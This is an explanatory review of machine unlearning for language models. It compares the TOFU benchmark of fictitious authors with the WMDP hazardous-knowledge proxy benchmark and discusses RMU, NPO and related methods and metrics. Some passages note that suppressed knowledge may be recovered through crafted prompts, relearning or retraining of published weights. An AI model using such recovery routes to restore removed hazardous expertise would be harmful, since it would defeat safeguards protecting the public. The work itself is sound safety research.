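# Whether Unlearning Results on Fictitious Data Transfer to Real Hazardous Knowledge

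## TOFU, WMDP and what it would mean for results to transfer

Machine unlearning refers to techniques for removing chosen knowledge from a trained AI model while keeping the rest, without the expense of retraining it from scratch. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of text that include things a developer may later want to remove from the model, such as a private person's details, a copyrighted novel, or knowledge of how to make a biological weapon.

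Much unlearning research uses invented facts. In TOFU, the usual test for language models, researchers teach a model facts about 200 fictitious authors and then try to make it forget some of them. Safety applications instead target real expertise, in virology for instance, that the model learned during pretraining, its main training run. A benchmark called WMDP approximates this case. Researchers disagree about how well success on the invented authors predicts success on real expertise, and the answer depends partly on what counts as success.

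### The ideal, and two reasons for wanting it

Researchers call the data whose content the model should lose the forget set, and the data whose content it should keep the retain set. Ideally, the unlearned model behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. One procedure achieves this by definition, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, point out: train a new model on the retain set alone. The result is a retain model. For a large language model this usually costs far too much, so practical methods adjust the existing model and try to end up close to where retraining would have led. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write the task as

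$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

where $p^*$ is the output distribution of the retrained model, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of output distributions the method can reach, and $D$ is some measure of distance.

This ideal doesn't require total ignorance, because a retrained model may still work out some forget-set answers from other data. For example, a model that never saw a Norwegian novelist's biography will still guess that she writes in Norwegian, and an unlearned model should guess the same.

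Early work on unlearning grew out of privacy law, especially the "right to be forgotten" in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Safety researchers later used the same tools to remove dangerous expertise from models. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) argues that these are two different problems. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the training data, $\mathcal{S}^{\text{full}}$ everything in it that conveys some concept, and $\mathcal{S}$ a forget set drawn from $\mathcal{S}^{\text{full}}$. For privacy, the model should match one trained on $\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{S}$. For safety, it should match one trained on $\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{S}^{\text{full}}$, even though the method is given only $\mathcal{S}$. The paper proposes calling the privacy version "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the safety version, though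 most of the literature uses one word for both.

A perfect result by the privacy standard can be nearly worthless for safety. Suppose the forget set is ten papers on a dangerous virus and the training data holds a hundred more like them. A model retrained without those ten would meet the privacy standard, but it would still know nearly everything in them.

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) argues that privacy is the most viable application of unlearning because the target is a specific, identifiable piece of data. A dangerous capability is harder to trace to specific data, since a model may rebuild it by recombining harmless knowledge that it kept. If that is right, even retraining without $\mathcal{S}^{\text{full}}$ might leave some of the danger in place.

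### TOFU: forgetting people who never existed

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) introduced the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (TOFU) with privacy in mind. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write profiles of 200 imaginary authors, with 20 question-answer pairs for each. One pair is about Carmen Montenegro's main genre, historical fiction. The researchers chose each author's birthplace, birth year, genre, parents' jobs and other details in advance, because without these details GPT-4 gave most authors a birth year between 1970 and 1980 and often used "echoes" and "whispers" in their book titles.

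The researchers then fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, which is a short extra training run. For Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, this raised the overlap between its answers and the true ones from 0.36 to 0.98, where 1 is complete overlap. After this training, they apply unlearning to a forget set of 2, 10 or 20 of the fictitious authors, and the rest form the retain set. They also ask the model about real authors and general world facts to test whether unlearning damages its other knowledge.

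Fine-tuning takes little compute, so anyone can also fine-tune a fresh copy on only the retain set. That copy is a true retain model, at least for the invented authors. TOFU's main score, forget quality, measures how closely the unlearned model resembles this retain model on the forget set.

Maini and colleagues have in mind a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a language model to forget them. They doubt that forgetting a former US president has a clear meaning, and they expect people to use the right to be forgotten mainly for documents that are rare in the training data. They see reason for optimism that a method can remove the facts about someone who appears only a few times without harming the model in general. TOFU therefore represents a case that its designers expected to be comparatively tractable, and they did not build it to represent dangerous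 expertise.

TOFU has become the default benchmark for unlearning in language models, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed." *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), a methods paper, uses TOFU for the right to be forgotten and WMDP for hazardous knowledge, and reports the WMDP results in an appendix.

### WMDP: questions that stand near the danger

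*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. An earlier version is also in circulation. The Center for AI Safety's announcement of that first release, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, lists 4,157 questions and an unlearning method named CUT, where the later paper has a simplified method named RMU.

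The WMDP questions are deliberate proxies for the most dangerous knowledge. A public list of the most dangerous facts would help an attacker, so the question writers chose closely related knowledge instead. Some questions cover a precursor, such as published research on enhancing pathogens, which someone would need before developing a new virus. Others cover a neighbouring topic in chemistry, or one component of a cyberweapon. Li and colleagues argue that low scores are more informative than high ones, because a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows.

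The WMDP paper has one check on whether its public questions are a good proxy for more hazardous knowledge. It uses 122 biology questions that were removed during drafting as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that scores on the public questions predict scores on the more sensitive ones, though it covers only one model and one field.

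Unlearning methods train on separate text rather than on the WMDP questions. For biology, the forget set consists of research papers that the question writers used. For cybersecurity, it consists of GitHub passages that Li and colleagues found by keyword and then filtered with a language model. The retain set is general text from Wikipedia.

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models. The scores below are the percentages of questions each model answered correctly before and after RMU. Random guessing would score 25%. MMLU is a standard exam covering many academic subjects.

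| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Scores on hazardous knowledge fell most of the way to chance, while the average general-knowledge score fell by one or two points. Some related subjects lost much more. On MMLU, Zephyr-7B's score fell from 52.4 to 25.9 in virology, which is about chance, and from 65.0 to 45.0 in computer security. These questions cover introductory topics that nobody wanted to remove. Li and colleagues attribute the loss partly to their retain set, because general Wikipedia text doesn't distinguish the virology to keep from the virology to remove. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general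 abilities.

Li and colleagues list TOFU among benchmarks built on "artificially chosen deletion sets" and present WMDP, by contrast, as a test on real-world information that could enable malicious use.

### Four methods

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower its loss, or error in predicting text. Gradient ascent instead adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, in the hope of roughly undoing the original learning.

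Gradient ascent maximizes a loss that has no upper bound. Zhang and colleagues show that it keeps updating the weights about as strongly even after the model has unlearned a fact, so the weights drift steadily further from their starting values. The model soon produces gibberish on every subject.

Gradient difference adds a counterweight. With $w$ for the weights, $S_F$ for the forget set, $S_R$ for the retain set and $L$ for the average loss, it minimises

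$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(S_F, w) + L(S_R, w)$$

The first term is gradient ascent and the second is ordinary training on what the model should keep. TOFU's version draws one random retain example for every forget example, so the compute required grows only with the size of the forget set.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) goes after the drift itself. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one better and one worse. NPO has only the worse ones, namely the answers in the forget set. In effect each step is a gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight

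$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_w^{\beta}}{\pi_w^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

where $\pi_w$ is the probability that the current model gives to the forget-set answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and $\beta$ is a setting. At the start the two probabilities are equal and $W$ is 1. As the answer becomes unlikely, $W$ falls towards zero and the pushing stops. In a simplified model that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the drift under gradient ascent grows in proportion to the number of steps, and under NPO only with its logarithm. On TOFU's 20-author task, NPO combined with training on the retain set was the only method they tested that reached a meaningful forget quality and kept most of the model's usefulness.

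RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, ignores the model's answers and works on its activations, the internal signals that pass from one layer of the network to the next. It minimises

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\,\lVert h_w(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\,\lVert h_w(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

Here $h_w$ is the activation at one chosen layer of the model under adjustment and $h_0$ is the activation at the same layer of the original. The first term pushes activations on forget-set text $x_f$ towards $c\,u$, a fixed random direction $u$ scaled up by $c$, which makes them hard for later layers to use. The second term, with strength $\alpha$, keeps activations on retain-set text $x_r$ close to their original values. Only three layers of the network change. The earlier CUT steered activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding,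 until Li and colleagues found that the effect depended on the size of the disturbance and hardly at all on its direction.

### Five differences between the benchmarks

| | TOFU | WMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Are the facts real? | Invented | Real |
| When did the model learn them? | In a short fine-tuning run just before the test | In pretraining |
| How do they relate to other knowledge? | Mostly isolated | Entangled with ordinary biology and computing |
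| Is the forget set known exactly? | Yes, down to each question-answer pair | No, related papers and web passages approximate it |
| What is the target? | Facts about individuals | A field of expertise |

Researchers have worried most about when the model learned the facts and how those facts relate to its other knowledge. *PULSE* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, notes that TOFU and similar tests cover only fine-tuned knowledge, and that the difficulty of unlearning pretrained knowledge may be very different. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026), also about image-and-text models, suggests a reason: a newly fine-tuned fact is only fairly loosely connected to the model's other knowledge, whereas pretraining may tie a fact to much other useful knowledge. But even fine-tuned facts are not always fully isolated. When Maini and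 colleagues used gradient difference to make Llama-2-7B forget ten invented authors, its answers about real authors also got worse, though its answers about general world facts barely changed.

Knowing the forget set exactly changes what an unlearning method has to do. Triantafillou and colleagues note that their two problems are the same when the forget set contains every training example of the concept. This holds for TOFU, whose forget set contains all the training data about the chosen authors. WMDP's forget set is a sample from a much larger literature, so the method has to generalise from it.

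TOFU and WMDP differ in all five properties, so if a method does well on one and badly on the other, that doesn't show which property is responsible. Chew and colleagues list a benchmark, OFFSIDE, that uses fine-tuning to teach models real-world facts. The objection that TOFU's facts are fictitious is therefore separate from the objection that models learn them through fine-tuning.

### Three things that could transfer

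In the weakest form of transfer, only the ranking of methods would carry over. If NPO beats gradient ascent on TOFU, it might also do so on virology, and a developer could then use TOFU to choose a method without trusting the absolute scores. The two founding papers don't show whether rankings transfer, because they have no method in common. Maini and colleagues tested gradient ascent, gradient difference and two relatives; Li and colleagues tested RMU against three others. Rankings can also change within a single benchmark. Chew and colleagues compared RMU with KL minimisation, a variant of gradient ascent that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones. RMU did clearly better at one learning rate (the size of each training step), but KL minimisation won by a wide margin at a rate five times higher. Claims about whether rankings transfer therefore mean little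 unless someone has tuned each method separately on each benchmark.

A developer deciding whether to unlearn at all needs to know how much wanted knowledge the model will lose for a given amount of forgetting. Chew and colleagues define this loss as the model's score on held-out concepts before unlearning minus its score on them afterwards. The size of the loss could fail to transfer even if the ranking of methods did transfer, because the best method on TOFU could still be the best on hazardous knowledge but destroy far more wanted knowledge there. The loss also depends heavily on the subject tested. Under RMU, Zephyr-7B lost 1 point on MMLU as a whole and about 26 on virology.

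Resistance to recovery is the most demanding of the three. Someone may try to recover the lost knowledge with a crafted prompt or a relearning test, which briefly retrains the unlearned model and checks whether the knowledge returns. For the private individual in one Wikipedia article, the main worry is probably an ordinary user asking an ordinary question, but dangerous expertise attracts people with a motive to try harder. Ren and colleagues class RMU among methods meant to suppress knowledge in the output, even if it remains in the model, although the Center for AI Safety's announcement presented unlearning as removing hazardous knowledge "altogether". How much any remaining knowledge matters depends on who holds the weights. A company that serves a model over the internet can unlearn just before serving it, which is the case Li and colleagues had in mind, but once a developer publishes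 the weights, anyone can retrain them.

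## The case for testing unlearning on fictitious data

Fictitious data helps most with measuring forgetting accurately, which is necessary before anyone can say whether a result transfers. With a real person or virus, it is hard to find out how often the facts appeared in a model's pretraining data, or in which documents. If the model still answers a question after unlearning, the method may have failed, or the answer may have come from a document left out of the forget set. Maini and colleagues invented the writers in their dataset so that the fine-tuning data would be the only source of each fact. If a model still gives Carmen Montenegro's genre after unlearning, it has either kept the fact or guessed it, and the retain model shows how often guessing works.

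Training that retain model takes only five passes over a few thousand short answers, and Maini and colleagues ran all their experiments on two GPUs. Unlearning is quick too. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) timed 15 configurations of existing methods on TOFU. The median run took about a minute to make a 1-billion-parameter model forget two authors, and about 85 minutes to make an 8-billion-parameter model forget ten. None of this work involves private or dangerous material, so researchers can publish every question, answer and model.

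WMDP has no comparable retain model. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) classes it among the tasks with no defined text to forget. To build a retain model, someone would have to decide which biology and computing texts convey the hazard, find them all, remove them from the training data and pretrain again. Without one, researchers compare WMDP scores with random guessing, which may be the wrong target. On MUSE, a benchmark built on real books and news, one model scored 59.4 on questions about the books before unlearning, and a model retrained without those books still scored 28.9. A model that had never seen the dangerous virology papers might likewise score above chance on WMDP, but nobody knows by how much.

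### Forget quality, step by step

TOFU's main score starts from a quantity called the truth ratio. For each question $q$ about a forgotten author, GPT-4 supplies one paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the true answer and five false answers $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_5$ in the same format. The ratio compares how probable the model finds them:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

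Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer, and the exponent keeps long answers from scoring lower just because of their length. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording the model trained on. They want to detect a model that no longer recites the sentence but still gives the correct answer a higher probability than incorrect ones.

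Suppose a model gives a length-adjusted probability of 0.60 to "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction" and an average of 0.15 to five versions that name other genres, such as romance. The truth ratio is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25, a clear sign that the model has learned the fact. If unlearning changes these probabilities to 0.30 and 0.27, the ratio rises to 0.90, and the true answer is only slightly more probable than the average false one.

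A ratio of 1 isn't the target for every question, because a retain model can guess some answers. TOFU therefore compares the whole spread of ratios in the two models, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For any value $x$, let $F_U(x)$ be the share of forget-set questions on which the unlearned model's ratio is at most $x$, and let $F_R(x)$ be the same share for the retain model. The test uses the widest gap between the two curves:

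$$D = \sup_x \lvert F_U(x) - F_R(x) \rvert$$

With $n$ questions for one model and $m$ for the other, the test declares the models different at significance level $\alpha$ when

$$D > \sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{\alpha}{2}}\;\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

Forget quality is the p-value, the smallest $\alpha$ at which this inequality holds. A high p-value means that the test doesn't detect a difference between the unlearned model and the retain model, and the usual threshold for passing is 0.05.

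At that mark the first factor is about 1.36. A model can therefore pass with a gap of up to about 0.10 on the 20-author task, which has 400 questions, and up to about 0.30 on the two-author task, which has only 40. Suppose that 30% of the unlearned model's ratios are at or below 0.5, against 10% of the retain model's, and that this is the widest gap between the curves. With 400 questions, a gap of 0.20 gives a p-value of about 0.0000002, so the model clearly fails. With 40 questions, the p-value is about 0.40, so it clearly passes. The smallest task is the least sensitive of the three, and a pass on it means only that 40 questions weren't enough to find a difference.

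Changes in the score can also mislead when people treat the p-value as a scale of how much a model has forgotten. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, tried to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forget two authors using gradient ascent. The p-value improved from about $10^{-21}$ to $10^{-5}$, but in the examples they print, the model still repeated the original answers exactly. When they recomputed the score with the original wording in place of the paraphrase, it fell to about $10^{-31}$. The model failed at the 0.05 mark either way, so the pass mark gave the right result here.

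Because researchers know which TOFU models have seen the facts, they can also test how well the measures work, which is hard to do on WMDP. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on the facts about 20 authors in various formats, and 30 on similar material without those facts. They checked how well each of 12 measures separated the two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The truth ratio scored highest, at 0.95, while simple word overlap with the true answer scored 0.79. The truth ratio did worse in a second check, which tested whether its results stayed stable when someone retrained the unlearned model on the forget set.

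### Early results and stated limits

The first results on TOFU were poor. In 2024 Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation and training the model to reply "I don't know". No method raised Llama-2-7B's forget quality above 0.01 on the two-author task, which is the easiest to pass. Some runs scored well on the larger tasks, but those models had become unusable, and some produced gibberish after two passes over the forget set. Newer methods do much better, so these figures are now mostly of historical interest.

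Maini and colleagues warn that a model that outputs gibberish can score high on forget quality. A broken model may assign about equally low probabilities to true and false answers, which gives it truth ratios like those of a model that never saw the facts. They therefore pair forget quality with model utility, which combines nine scores on the retained authors, real authors and world facts. Utility is a harmonic mean, so a single score near zero makes the overall figure low.

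This safeguard has a gap, because utility is not measured on the forget set. Turani and colleagues tested a method called GRUN, which intervenes only when a question seems to concern the forgotten authors. On a 3-billion-parameter model and the two-author task, one version reached a forget quality of 0.58 with no loss of utility. But its answers about the forgotten authors scored 0.07 on a classifier that rates text from 0 (gibberish) to 1 (clean). A retain model would have given fluent but wrong answers. A company that only wants to block questions about viruses might accept gibberish there, but it fails by TOFU's standard, and neither headline score reflected that.

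Maini and colleagues call the restriction to fine-tuned knowledge a limitation "by design", which they accept in order to know exactly what the model has seen and to get a retain model with little compute. They also leave out two other tasks: forgetting a single fact about a person while keeping the rest, and removing a behaviour. They expect that finding suitable forget and retain sets will be a problem in its own right in real use, but they supply exact ones because existing methods need to improve even with that help.

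### Does failure on TOFU predict failure elsewhere?

That reason suggests using TOFU as an initial screen. If a method can't remove isolated facts when researchers supply the exact data, it should also fail on knowledge that is closely connected to everything else the model has learned. Researchers could therefore skip larger experiments on methods that fail. Passing would prove little, because the method would still be untested under harder conditions.

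RMU doesn't fit this argument well. Turani and colleagues score forgetting from 0 to 1, and retain models get about 0.6 on the two-author task. RMU scored 0.15, 0.08 and 0.02 on Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, barely above the same models before unlearning. A developer who had used that TOFU run to screen methods would have rejected RMU, even though it brought WMDP scores most of the way down to chance.

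Dorna and colleagues got a very different result. They gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials on the 20-author task, and RMU came second with an overall score of 0.52, just behind SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, at 0.53. RMU went past the retain model's level of forgetting but lost a good deal of utility. Turani and colleagues kept RMU's main settings at their defaults for all three model sizes and used smaller forget sets. Tuning and task size probably explain most of the disagreement, although neither experiment separates their effects. A failure on TOFU is therefore weak evidence against a method that hasn't been properly tuned.

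Even a well-tuned method could fail on TOFU and still be useful against hazardous knowledge, because the benchmarks penalize different mistakes. On TOFU, a method can fail by forgetting too much. In the ten-author runs by Turani and colleagues, gradient ascent got the lowest p-value the test can produce, about $10^{-119}$, because its truth ratios didn't overlap with the retain model's. WMDP has no penalty for knowing less than a retain model would. TOFU also requires a method to forget some invented authors while keeping many others written in the same style, whereas RMU's retain set on WMDP was general Wikipedia text. A method that erases a whole subject would therefore do badly on TOFU but could do well on WMDP.

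As a rule of thumb, it is reasonable to infer from some failures on fictitious data that a method will also fail on real hazardous knowledge. If a well-tuned method can't reduce a model's knowledge of invented authors without severely damaging the model in general, there is reason to doubt it would work on virology. Damage to the model's knowledge of neighbouring authors, or a poor match with the retain model, is much weaker evidence.

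### A method that works on both benchmarks

Turani and colleagues offer the most direct evidence for transfer, using their own method, GUARD-IT, which changes the model's activations as it answers and leaves its weights unchanged. They first sort the forget set into clusters by topic and record the model's average activation for each cluster at one layer. A small separate model then compares each question with the clusters. If the question is close enough to one of them, GUARD-IT rotates the main model's activation away from that cluster's direction without changing the activation's length. Otherwise, it leaves the activation as it is.

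On TOFU, GUARD-IT scored at least 0.53 for forgetting on all three Llama models, whether they had to forget two authors or ten, and utility stayed within 0.01 of its original value. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, it cut Zephyr-7B's score from 43.1% to 26.5%, slightly below the 28.2% published for RMU, while MMLU fell by less than a point. Turani and colleagues conclude that these results point to "a shared mechanism between memorization removal and capability control".

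This is evidence that one design can do well on both benchmarks, but the shared mechanism may lie mostly in GUARD-IT itself. It first recognises the topic of a question, which works the same way however the main model learned the material. On TOFU, plain word matching recognised topics as well as the small model did. Recognition doesn't fully explain the results, since an instruction to refuse, triggered by the same questions, scored only 0.13 for forgetting on the smallest Llama model. But Turani and colleagues also had to choose the rotation's layer and strength again for WMDP, and they report that the choice of layer mattered more there than on TOFU. They suggest that WMDP depends on higher-level reasoning, while TOFU depends on retrieving a memorised fact.

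The WMDP result also covers only one model and one field. The knowledge stays in the weights, so anyone who has them can restore the original model by removing the add-on. GUARD-IT's success therefore supports transfer for a company that serves a model over the internet, but it isn't evidence about whether methods that edit the weights transfer.

### Putting the invented facts into pretraining

Researchers can keep most of TOFU's control without relying on fine-tuning if they plant the facts in the pretraining data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained pairs of models on the same web text, up to 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was also trained on inserted passages, each repeated a set number of times between 1 and 256. Some were invented biographies, such as that of Dora Sloan, a competitive diver born in Phoenix, Arizona. Others were real, including extracts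 from little-read books. The model without insertions shows how a model behaves without training on these passages.

Wei and colleagues tested unlearning on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Half of the items that the model had seen 256 times made up the forget set, and the other half were close neighbours that it should keep. They tried RMU, a related method called representation rerouting, and SatImp, which adjusts how much each part of the training loss counts. The goal was a model that performed on the forget set like the model trained without insertions, and everywhere else like the original model.

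No method met the target on either the biographies or the books, despite a search over settings for each. All three lowered performance on the forget set, but also on the neighbours. When Wei and colleagues used the neighbours as the retain set, the pattern stayed much the same, but RMU and representation rerouting did worse.

This gives TOFU some support. Maini and colleagues saw similar damage in 2024, when gradient difference sharply worsened answers about the retained authors as well as the forgotten ones. SatImp did best in Hubble, and it also produced more forgetting than RMU in every TOFU comparison by Turani and colleagues. That is one pair of methods, tested with different models and settings, so it is only weak evidence that rankings carry over. Hubble also has no matching test in which the same model learns the same facts by fine-tuning, so it can't show how much of the difficulty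 comes from pretraining. Items repeated 256 times also aren't typical of rare private facts.

The fix takes a lot of compute. The Hubble project used about 200,000 GPU-hours. Its models are public, though, so others can reuse them if the inserted texts suit their question.

Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) worry that a model may store fine-tuned facts, like TOFU's, differently from facts it learned early in training. In *Behemoth*, they therefore train models entirely on synthetic facts, using only 31 million parameters to keep the compute low. Each fact links a subject to an object through a relationship, as in "Mary works at Acme". A typical model learns six facts about each of 120,000 subjects with 95% accuracy in about a day on one GPU.

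Iofinova and Alistarh made a model "forget" a relationship by retraining it to give the same answer for every subject, as if everyone worked at one company. This is closer to overwriting than to the methods tested on TOFU. It worked, but accuracy on the other relationships fell to between 70% and 80%. In another experiment, one relationship completely determined a second. Retraining all the weights to forget the first barely changed the second, so anyone could still work out the forgotten answer from it. In a third, the model learned where Mary works, where her employer is and where she lives. Forgetting where she works had practically no effect on the model's knowledge of where she lives, although that followed from the other two facts.

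Invented facts can therefore be hard to remove cleanly, at least when a model learns them from the start and they depend on one another. It is unclear how far this applies to large models, because Iofinova and Alistarh chose the number of facts to nearly fill each small model's capacity. The same change might do less damage to a model with spare capacity.

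## The case that fictitious tests make unlearning look too easy

Critics of TOFU mostly accept that it measures forgetting precisely, but object that its facts are unusually easy to remove. Gradient ascent and related methods work much like fine-tuning in reverse, so they may just undo the short run that taught the model about the invented authors. A model's knowledge of viruses comes from pretraining, so there is no short, recent run to undo, and it is entangled with ordinary biology and medicine. Chew and colleagues make this argument about image-and-text models, and conclude that strong results on fine-tuned facts don't necessarily carry over to facts learned in pretraining.

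If the critics are right, unlearning should remove fine-tuned facts sooner than pretrained ones, with less damage to other knowledge and less of the targeted knowledge left in the model. Researchers have compared the two kinds of knowledge on each point, but their pretrained examples are mostly celebrities and landmarks, and none of the direct comparisons below uses hazardous knowledge.

### Real people and places against invented ones

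Chew and colleagues' GEMMU benchmark has the most closely matched comparison. It pairs real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with invented ones such as Scarlet Whispers Abbey. The researchers fine-tuned two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on the invented sets, then ran NPO on the real and invented sets with identical settings. Performance on the invented sets collapsed within the first pass over the forget set, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly in both models.

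This comparison is decent evidence about speed, but speed is a weak measure of difficulty because a developer can lengthen a slow run or raise the learning rate. The comparison doesn't show how much wanted knowledge the model has lost by the time it forgets the target, which is the important question. NPO also came last of nine methods in GEMMU's main test, on both models. The speed gap persists but is smaller when averaged over eight methods, because some methods barely forget anything and others wreck the model.

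Chew and colleagues criticise other benchmarks for giving every method the same settings, but they use the same settings for real and invented knowledge, which might also need different ones. Fixed settings do show which kind of knowledge disappears faster under the same treatment, and they chose GEMMU's settings using the real sets alone, so tuning gave the invented sets no advantage. But fixed settings can't show which kind is harder to remove when a developer tunes the method for each.

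The questions in this comparison also came with pictures, so a model can fail one because it no longer recognises a face, even if it retains everything it learned about the person. On Qwen3-VL-8B, RMU cut multiple-choice accuracy on picture questions about real concepts from 88.8% to 2.5%, but accuracy on text-only questions fell only from 86.3% to 83.9%. The rapid collapse on invented faces may therefore show mainly that a newly learned link between a face and a name breaks easily, and a written question about virology doesn't depend on any such link.

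*PULSE* measured how much unlearning damages a model's general abilities and found far more damage from unlearning real people than fictional ones. It fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on 100 fictional people and unlearned 50 of them. Separately, it unlearned 20 real celebrities whom the original model had already learned well. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model, and NPO. Unlearning the fictional people lowered the model's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, by at most about 10%, while unlearning the celebrities lowered it by over 90%.

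A loss of 90% means the model has practically stopped working, which gradient ascent can also cause by running for too long. The paper mentions LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed, only for the experiments on fictional people. If the celebrity runs changed all the weights, that alone could explain much of the gap. Such choices matter in this model. In another experiment in the paper, gradient ascent left the MMBench score at 71.1 when it updated both the language model and the part that connects it to the image encoder, but at 48.8 when it updated the language model alone. The PULSE result fits the critics' claim, but it is poor evidence for the size of the effect.

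An earlier text-only study, *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2024), compared unlearning 20 invented authors from TOFU with unlearning 20 celebrities. It tested five unlearning methods on Llama-2-7B, using 20 questions about each person. Unlearning a celebrity damaged the model's knowledge of other celebrities about as much as the rest of its knowledge. But when the target was an invented author, three of the five methods damaged knowledge of the other invented authors more than anything else. The paper concluded that fine-tuned knowledge is more vulnerable than pretrained knowledge.

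That conclusion only partly supports the critics. If knowledge of invented authors is fragile as a group, TOFU may exaggerate how easily a method removes its target, but it should also exaggerate the damage to neighbouring facts. The choice of retain set may also explain the result. Ma and colleagues used general trivia, so training on the retain set encouraged models to preserve real-world knowledge but not facts about the other invented authors. All three methods that showed the effect train on the retain set, while plain gradient ascent, which doesn't, did not show it. NPO is an exception, since their version used the retain set but didn't show the effect.

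### How much is left behind

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, tested for leftover knowledge by asking each question 50 times with high randomness. They kept the answer that overlapped most with the true one and scored the overlap from 0 to 1. After unlearning, the best answer often scored above 0.80 for real public figures, from a benchmark called RWKU, but only around 0.60 for TOFU's fictitious authors, with individual runs between 0.36 and 0.79. They took this as a sign that pretrained knowledge is hard to remove fully.

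But unlearning hadn't worked in many of the runs on real people. In 17 of the 24, the model scored higher after unlearning than before on ordinary questions, asked once and without randomness. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, rose from 0.63 to between 0.70 and 0.77. A model that still answers correctly when asked once will almost certainly do so at least once in 50 attempts. In the run with the most forgetting, gradient ascent on 30 people with Llama-3-8B, the ordinary score fell from 0.79 to 0.27. The best of 50 answers then scored 0.57, close to the typical TOFU result.

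Some of the gap survives a fairer comparison. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B to refuse questions about 30 real people, its ordinary score fell to 0.46, but its best answers still scored 0.92. The two-author TOFU runs had similar ordinary scores of 0.50 to 0.53, but their best answers scored only 0.74 to 0.79. Those runs used gradient ascent and its variants on an older model, Llama-2-7B, so the difference could come from the method or the model. Refusal training mainly teaches a model what to say, so one would expect it to leave more of the knowledge in the model.

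### A proof that forgetting must cost something

Chew and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for the difference. Let $w_0$ be the weights of the pretrained model and $w_u$ the weights after unlearning. Let $s_{\text{target}}$ and $s_{\text{heldout}}$ measure the model's knowledge of the target and of other concepts it should keep. Forgetting succeeds when the target score falls to a threshold $\tau$ or below, so the required forgetting is $\gamma = s_{\text{target}}(w_0) - \tau$. The damage to retained knowledge is the fall in $s_{\text{heldout}}$.

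The first half of their Proposition 1 concerns fine-tuned knowledge. The model didn't know the target before fine-tuning, so going back to $w_0$ removes it at zero retention cost. The second half concerns pretrained knowledge, and gives a minimum cost under certain assumptions:

$$s_{\text{heldout}}(w_0) - s_{\text{heldout}}(w_u) \;\ge\; \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

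Here $K$ limits how much the target score can change per unit of distance the weights move, so lowering the score by $\gamma$ requires moving them at least $\gamma/K$. The constant $\varepsilon_0$ limits how quickly small changes could improve the held-out knowledge, and should be small if the model is already close to its best. The constant $\mu$ sets the size of a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. Moving the weights a distance $d$ then reduces the held-out knowledge by at least $\tfrac{\mu}{2}d^2 - \varepsilon_0 d$, and setting $d = \gamma/K$ gives the bound.

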